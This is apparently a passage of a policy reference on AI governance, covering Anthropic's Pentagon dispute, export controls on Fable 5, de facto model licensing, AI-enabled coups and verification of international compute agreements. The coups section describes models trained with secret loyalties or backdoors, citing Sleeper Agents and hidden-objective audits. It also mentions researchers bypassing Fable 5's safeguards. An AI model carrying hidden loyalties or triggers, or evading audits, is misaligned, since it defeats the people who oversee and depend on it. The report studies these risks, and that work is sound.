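Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the armed forces from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts must permit "any lawful use".

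Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation went beyond a government's right to decline to buy a product, because it also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

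Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the California court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

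Both rulings could stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic argues that they conflict, and in October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

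The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in software that a supplier can't alter or withhold during a war. But it could have met much of that interest by buying from another supplier. Punishing a company for its terms also discourages other companies from setting their own.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

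The department didn't publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets officials tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

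The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order did little to stop foreign attackers, who could use Kimi instead. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the government published no evidence to compare it with.

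The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had already refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence that retaliation was not the only motive. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, yet two weeks after the order it agreed to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials may have been worried about hacking and also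 harsher on a company they disliked.

### A voluntary system that works like licensing

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence.

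Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the result licensing in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that Anthropic's treatment showed other developers what might happen if they refused. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration approved it in July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order amounts to licensing in practice.

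The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but has kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments. A normal licensing law would give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

Another Just Security analysis argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory system with no basis in statute. This protects companies less than it seems to, because AI develops faster than courts decide cases. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, whereas Anthropic waited more than six months for an appeals ruling on the Pentagon's designation. A developer whose lead lasts 5 to 18 months could win in court after its model was obsolete.

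Letting officials use their discretion in secret also makes favouritism easier. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions, at first over safety and later over speech. Neither gives an example of such abuse under the framework, but the framework's secrecy would make it hard to detect.

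The companies accept some government control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set out in law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI want written rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Their support is partly self-interested, because established developers can afford a formal review more easily than new competitors can.

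### What companies can do in return

Governments depend on the companies they are trying to control. The NSA, where Goldstein placed Anthropic's engineers in June, is part of the department that had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The 180-day removal period allowed for some overlap, but the arrangement suggests that at least one part of the Pentagon valued what another was trying to remove.

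A single company has less leverage when a rival can replace it. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the sale. The industry as a whole has more leverage, because no government can replace all the leading developers at once and their spending on data centres supports economic growth.

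Companies also spend money on elections. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and the pro-safety groups did well. That is some evidence that money can't easily buy AI policy, but many of the winning candidates would probably have won anyway in such a strongly Democratic year.

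### How China controls its AI companies

China openly licenses the AI services its public can use. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a public chatbot must register it with the internet regulator, pass a security assessment and keep its output consistent with "core socialist values". The regulator publishes lists of the services it has approved, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024, and in this narrow respect the Chinese system is more transparent than the American framework.

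Chinese companies are far less able than American ones to resist their government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within days they halted his company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. In the United States, Anthropic called a government order mistaken on the day it arrived, sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, but no Chinese developer could expect to do the same. The Chinese government also overrides its companies' commercial interests, as when it held back the Nvidia chips many of them wanted.

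Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition software after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the hope that dictatorship would hold back a technology industry.

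The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the American and Chinese governments' next steps will depend on how they perceive AI's risks and on leaps in its abilities. A sudden advance could move both countries towards direct state control. This would be a bigger change for the United States, because its companies can appeal to courts, voters and a free press.

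### Six influences on the form of government

Dafoe's 2018 agenda lists six factors that affect whether a government is liberal and democratic. The table gives his examples of how AI could change each one. Where he gives none, the example is this report's own.

| Factor | How AI could strengthen rulers or elites | How AI could strengthen citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Income moves from workers to the owners of AI | Governments tax the gains and share them |
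| Surveillance | Software infers people's plans and friendships from their data | Citizens monitor officials; encryption lets police search data for crimes without reading the rest |
| Repression | Autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse orders | Civilians use AI to document abuses |
| Persuasion | Propaganda adapts to each person | Filters flag unreliable news and find counter-arguments |
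| Personal advisers | The adviser's owner influences what it recommends | People understand politics at little cost |
| Collective action | The state finds and disrupts opposition groups early | People find allies and coordinate their votes |

As an example of better coordination, Dafoe imagines a voter who promises to support a third party only if 40% of the electorate does the same. Without such promises, supporters may abandon the party because each expects the others to. He thought personal advisers would arrive late because they seemed to need something close to human-level AI. Hundreds of millions of people now have a rough version of such an adviser, so that prediction looks too pessimistic.

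Experiments suggest that AI can both persuade citizens and help them find common ground. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. Further training could make a model up to about 50% more persuasive, but the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used a model to write statements summarising what a divided group could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage is small, but a model can mediate for thousands of groups at once.

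How AI shifts power depends largely on who runs the systems. A government can require chatbots to favour it, as China does, and can buy surveillance cameras with public money. Citizens have to organise before they can use AI against a state that is already organised. This gives existing dictatorships an early advantage, whereas in a democracy the same tools might also help opposition parties, newspapers or courts.

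### How AI could make a coup easier

People trying to seize power illegally have needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or talk. If each helper has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with ten helpers stays secret about 90% of the time, and a plot with a thousand stays secret about once in 23,000 attempts. Real people copy one another, so their choices aren't independent and the calculation is only illustrative, but it shows how much a plotter would gain by replacing people with AI.

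*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways people might use AI to seize power. A president or company chief could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey that one person. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on when it helped train its successors. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Automated research increases the last two dangers, because fewer employees would know what a laboratory was building.

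In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson describes three routes to power. Plotters might subvert an existing army that relied on AI, a private group might build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to gradually dismantle checks and balances.

Experiments suggest that AI models could hold secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. Auditors therefore have a reasonable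 chance of finding a hidden loyalty if the developer lets them inspect the model and its training data, but a company leader who had planned that loyalty would have strong reason to refuse.

No army yet relies on robots to hold streets and buildings, which is an obvious objection to the military routes to power. A leader could begin gradual autocratisation without such robots, using software that monitors opponents and does the work of officials who resign. Rival politicians and judges could use AI to resist, but only if they had access to comparable systems.

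AI might be a more dependable check than soldiers if developers trained every copy to refuse unlawful orders. But copies of one model behave alike, so anyone who removed that training once would remove it from all of them. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that plotters might lose control of the AI, because they would have to trust it to seize power for them with few people left to restrain it.

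Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models not to assist coups, outside experts to check for secret loyalties, and governments to buy AI from several suppliers. The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it is to decide who should set the rules. If companies write them, a company could influence the armed forces through its model, which is close to the risk the appeals court accepted. If the Pentagon allows any lawful use, the protection depends on who decides what is lawful, which would itself be in dispute during an attempted coup. Rules made by a legislature and checked by independent auditors would avoid both problems, but the United States has no such rules for military AI models.

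### The intelligence curse

A ruler might also keep power legally and stop caring about citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue need fewer productive taxpayers, so they have less reason to provide schools or share power. If AI did most economic work, every government with access to it could be in that position. Drago and Laine expect the outcome to become fixed within one to five years of AI outperforming people at most jobs.

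In an example made for this reference, a programme costs 1 unit and makes workers 10% more productive, and the government taxes income at 30%.

| Situation | National income | Workers' share | Extra tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers produce most income | 100 | 60% | 1.8 |
| AI replaces workers, and income stays the same | 100 | 10% | 0.3 |
| AI makes the country ten times richer | 1,000 | 10% | 3.0 |

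The programme pays for itself in the first and last cases. So a fall in workers' share of income is not enough to produce the curse, which depends on how much workers produce in absolute terms. Drago and Laine's argument holds only if AI is both better and cheaper than people at almost everything, so that even cheap improvements in human skill earn the state little.

Evidence for the comparison between AI and oil is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong.

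Pensioners are another counterexample. They produce little, but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Pessimists reply that people have voting rights only because they are needed as workers and soldiers. If they are right, citizens might lose the vote once AI replaces their labour, so the vote couldn't be relied on to protect them. There is no historical test of this, because every society so far has needed its people's labour. The pessimists' argument is strongest for dictatorships, where citizens have little protection apart from their usefulness.

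People often cite recent pay figures as an early sign of such a change. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

It is uncertain how much AI has contributed to the decline in labour's share of income. Dafoe described a falling labour share in 2018, when AI could do far less, and linked it partly to the growth of very large technology companies. If AI were now replacing many workers, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the increase at 2.1% over the year, at the low end of its recent range. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, so a boom in short-lived AI chips can reduce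 labour's share even if AI replaces no workers. The figures are consistent with an early effect of AI, but they would look similar without one.

### AI as an election issue

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. These surveys show which way people lean but not how much they care, since respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a safety rule.

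Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Yet Transformer, a publication about AI, concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

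Voters care most about AI where it affects them through local data centres and electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the state's electricity commission in November 2025 after campaigning on power prices. Data centres were part of that campaign, but Georgians were also paying for an expensive nuclear plant. Most of the affected projects were delayed rather than blocked, and their total value is small compared with the industry's yearly spending, so until now opposition has affected where companies build more than how much they build.

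Losing jobs to machines could push voters in different directions. Dafoe cites research from 17 European countries in which people whose jobs were easier to automate were more supportive of redistribution. He also cites a study of 15 European democracies that linked exposure to automation with support for nationalist and radical-right parties. A public angry about AI might therefore demand higher taxes on its owners or barriers against foreigners, though only the taxes would directly address the loss of income.

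### How domestic politics limits foreign policy

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A negotiator needs terms that the other country will accept and that the legislature and public at home will approve. A treaty with China on AI would need two-thirds of the US Senate to approve it. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could abandon it as easily. Members of both parties also oppose selling advanced chips to China, which limits what a president can offer Beijing in return for restraint.

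Public opinion can push a government into a technology race as well as out of one. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration already knew about Soviet progress and tried to persuade Americans that it mattered little. Dafoe recounts that public alarm prevailed, and within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy. An impressive Chinese AI model could similarly alarm voters who now say they want caution.

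Controls aimed at domestic risks also have drawbacks abroad. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals win foreign customers. Businesses outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 without notice in June, which gave them a reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model as a backup.

Chinese leaders face no competitive national elections, and surveys suggest they are under less public pressure than American leaders to slow AI development. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The Communist Party also worries about unemployment and unrest, so large job losses could restrain it too.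 For now, Beijing could probably accept or reject an agreement on AI with less regard for public opinion than Washington could. But because China has fewer independent journalists and courts, foreigners would also find it harder to learn whether Beijing was keeping its word.

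## How AI agreements between states could be run and checked

A government has little reason to limit its own AI if it can't tell whether a rival is keeping its word. An agreement therefore needs a way to check compliance and somebody to do the checking.

Dafoe describes a range of political remedies for an AI race, from norms through agreements and treaties to institutions. A norm is a shared understanding of which visible actions are unacceptable and how others will respond to them. States don't have to sign it, but it tends to be crude. A treaty spells out what compliance means and how states will enforce it, so it can work better, but states have to cooperate more closely to conclude one. An institution such as the World Trade Organization adds permanent staff who can rule on unclear cases, check compliance and sometimes enforce the rules.

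Dafoe observes that cooperation often begins with norms, moves to weak treaties between two countries or within a region, and ends in institutions. This process can be slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force 25 years after the first atomic bomb, whereas new AI capabilities now spread between countries within a year.

### Six conditions for cooperation

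Dafoe also suggested six conditions that make states more likely to cooperate on AI. The 2018 scores in this table are his, and the 2026 scores are this reference's judgement.

| Condition | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Good, if states came to fear catastrophe | Better: many leaders now ask for controls, and Washington and Beijing discuss the risks |
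| The rivals otherwise trust each other | Fairly good, compared with past arms races | Worse, after years of export controls and smuggling |
| They agree on what compliance means | Poor | Still poor: proposed caps on training differ a thousandfold |
| Others can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Poor, though technology might help | Slightly better: inspections could start now, but most technical methods are unfinished |
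| A state loses little if its rival cheats | Poor, though technology might help | Worse: AI speeds up AI research, so a cheat may gain more in less time |
| States have few other reasons to cheat | Poor | Worse: AI is worth far more to companies and armed forces |

The fifth condition depends partly on breakout time, which is how long a cheating state needs to get from its first violation to a dangerous capability. A state that stopped training large models but kept its data centres could resume training the day it decided to. If a dangerous training run takes 100 days, other governments have at most 100 days to notice it, agree on what they have seen and respond.

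A disaster could improve the first condition quickly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to fast, deep cooperation, even between great-power rivals. Verification methods take years to develop, so governments that wait for a shock before funding them will then have few to choose from.

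### Who would run an agreement

Dafoe sketches four possible institutions, each more powerful than the last. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes another four. Its lead author is Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, not Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and Dafoe is a co-author.

| Model | What it would do | Whose consent it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
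| Standards agency (Dafoe) | Define safe practice, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance | Governments that will write its standards into law | Nobody checks whether they do |
| Inspecting body (Dafoe) | Check compliance, rule on violations and authorise sanctions | Every state with frontier AI, which must admit inspectors | Members may decline to impose the sanctions |
| Enforcing body (Dafoe) | Compel compliance by its own means | Great powers, which must let it coerce them | They have strong reasons to refuse |
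| International monopoly (Dafoe) | Develop and control the dangerous technology itself | The United States and China, which must give up their own projects | A secret rival project, or abuse by whoever runs the monopoly |
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho) | Report what experts agree on | Governments, which would probably nominate the experts | Thin research and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho) | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor them | At least the states with frontier developers | Standards lag behind the technology |
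| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho) | Buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Funders, and developers willing to license their models | It may spread dangerous abilities, and access alone may help poor countries little |
| AI Safety Project (Ho) | Do safety research on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies that must open their models to outsiders | Companies fear theft, and researchers leave the places where AI is built |

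The commission is the easiest to set up because it can't impose obligations on anyone. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line. A recent assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. There was far less research on the risks of advanced AI when Lewis Ho and colleagues wrote, so they doubted that a broadly representative commission could reach a useful consensus.

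Bodies that set rules have to persuade states to join. Countries bar flights from places the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified, and Ho and colleagues suggest they could likewise refuse AI imports from uncertified countries. Members might also get access to advanced models or computing power. That would appeal to Kenya or Moldova, but the United States already has the best models and most of the chips. So the incentives work best on the countries whose consent matters least. China is a partial exception because it is short of chips, although its treatment of the H200 suggests it wouldn't accept just any deal to get more.

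### The Baruch Plan

Governments have already debated an international monopoly on a dangerous technology. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the US State Department, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations that June, adding penalties that no Security Council member could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

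The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with the bombs destroyed before controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. The American sequence would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet one would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check Soviet laboratories. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

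An AI agreement would face the same problem of who concedes first. If the United States paused first, it would give up its lead before it had inspected anything. If China admitted inspectors first, it would reveal its weaknesses to a rival that had not slowed down. A workable agreement would probably have to proceed in small, matched steps, so that neither side ever conceded much more than the other. But the Baruch Plan is only one case, and Stalin might have rejected any version of it because he already had a crash programme under way.

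### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a smaller role. Most countries run their own nuclear plants and let the agency check that they don't divert material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists its methods: accounting for declared material, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. An AI agency could copy most of them, because chips, like uranium, are physical goods that inspectors can count and have a narrow supply chain.

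The IAEA's failures are as useful to study as its methods. In the 1980s, its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, attribute this failure partly to routine inspection of known facilities. The agency afterwards began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities. In North Korea, enforcement failed even though detection had worked. The agency's samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium in 1992, but North Korea refused further inspections, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

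The nuclear analogy is weakest in three places. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises from the inspections it requires of its other members, but an AI agreement would be pointless unless it covered the United States and China. Nuclear inspectors also have a stable threshold, the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls each year. Finally, people and businesses already use AI every day, so a regulator would have to separate dangerous uses of chips from an enormous number of harmless ones.

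Treaties between the superpowers are a better precedent for inspecting a powerful rival. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the missile bases. The paper argues that no equivalent measurement can reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm. That is true of a model's capabilities, but inspectors can measure the chips and electricity it uses, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on such measurements.

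### Declaring and locating chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing.

Verification would start with each state declaring its AI chips, their owners and the buildings that house them. Other states would compare this list with records from the few companies that make and package chips. Existing chips would be harder to verify than new ones, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) show in *How to Catch a GPU*. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave about a million unaccounted for. China would also have to decide whether to declare hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, so an agreement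 might need an amnesty for their owners.

Inspectors then have to confirm where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in each building and install cameras to check that none are removed. They could do this now, but only with access to the building.

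A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the owner may have delayed it. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, passed a US House committee unanimously in March 2026.

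A state could defeat this method by extracting a chip's secret key, taking over one of the servers or using unusually fast private links. The method also depends on trust in the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians had called for tracking features in exported chips. Beijing is unlikely to accept a security feature that an American company designed to enforce American export controls. It might accept one that engineers from both countries had examined, but nobody has yet built a chip with such a feature.

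### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors who reach the right building may still be deceived by its owner. American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of everyone they meet and test whether the machines run.

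They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had secretly moved its chips abroad would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden would be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. But a Chinese company won't send its chips to an American embassy, so an agreement between rivals would need a neutral place to receive them.

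A video inspection costs less than an in-person visit, but AI can now fake live video. The auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than visits and would reserve visits for the riskiest sites.

Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost. Anthropic invited METR's review but still redacted much of METR's evidence, and American companies would be far more wary of Chinese officials, who might learn methods worth years of research. Baker and colleagues therefore want trusted devices to examine sensitive data and report only whether the owner has complied.

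### Classifying what the chips compute

The same chip can be used to serve customers or to train a banned model, so inspectors also need to know how it is being used. In *compute accounting*, the owner logs every job, inspectors check the log, and the owner then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Inspectors can check a log by re-running some of the jobs and comparing the results. Suppose 3% of the entries are false and the inspectors re-run 100 entries at random. The chance that they pick at least one false entry is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance that they detect one is lower, because re-running a false entry may not expose it. Baker and colleagues list detecting carefully forged jobs as an unsolved problem. The two sides would also need a data centre that both trusted with their secrets.

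Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a model answering users sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, say 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could serve customers but could not easily join a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, would allow such limits, as well as limits on chips' speed and numerical precision. However, developers are learning to train over slower links, and training by trial and error can resemble ordinary use because it consists largely of a model producing answers.

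Researchers are also trying to classify computing work from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 draws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, which avoids having to trust every chip inside. A method that works in cooperative tests may fail against a state that disguises its work, so Scher and Thiergart expect power readings alone to be unreliable.

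People are a simpler source of information. Inspectors can interview staff, and governments can protect whistleblowers. Neither requires new technology, and a large secret project needs many employees, any of whom might reveal it. But because China's courts and press are weaker, these methods would expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones.

| Step | Available in 2026 | Still missing |
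|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | Production, sales and customs records | A complete register of existing chips |
| Locate them | Visits, cameras and basic timing checks | Timing checks that a hostile state can't fake |
| Inspect data centres | Planned and surprise visits | Inspections that reliably expose deliberate deception without revealing trade secrets |
| Classify the work | Owners' logs, power readings and interviews | Shared data centres, tamper-proof monitors and reliable tests for forged jobs |
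| Find hidden sites | Satellites for large sites, and spies | Dependable detection of small sites |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking compliance, three technical and three based on people. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, though closer physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement signed today would therefore require far more intrusive inspections than one signed in five years, and intrusive inspections are the measure the great powers are least likely to accept.

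### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verification would fail first in the search for hidden chips. A data centre can be identified in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with about 10,000 H100s uses 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

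An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and none of the four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers. But the test included no sites whose owners were trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips, and perhaps even 100,000.

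### How many chips a violation takes

Whether 10,000 hidden chips matter depends on the size of the training runs an agreement forbids. The draft treaty mentioned above would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two others set it at 10²⁷.

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose that a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of this capacity. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs

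10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

A training run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 290 chips for 100 days if each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer can train an equally capable model a year later with about 97 of the same chips in the same time.

| Size of the original run | Chips needed now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
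|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 97 | 33 | 11 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 960 | 320 | 110 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 11,000 |

Strict limits on training compute are the hardest to check from outside. Satellites could probably find a site big enough for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, but a cap at that level would have allowed even Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁴ would forbid models like DeepSeek-V3.2, which took about four times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. But a state could repeat DeepSeek's final run in 100 days with about 1,200 chips, far too few for satellites to find reliably.

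The run that needs 97 chips uses only a third of 10²⁴ operations, so it would be legal under a fixed cap. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap every year and monitor smaller and smaller sites. The draft treaty would monitor clusters of more than about 16 H100s, but at this rate fewer than 16 chips would be enough to reach that capability within three years.

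Compute accounting would need to be very precise. In a declared data centre with 10,000 chips, 290 chips are less than 3% of the total, so an owner who hid 3% of its computing could complete the banned run within 100 days. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, hiding 0.3% would be enough.

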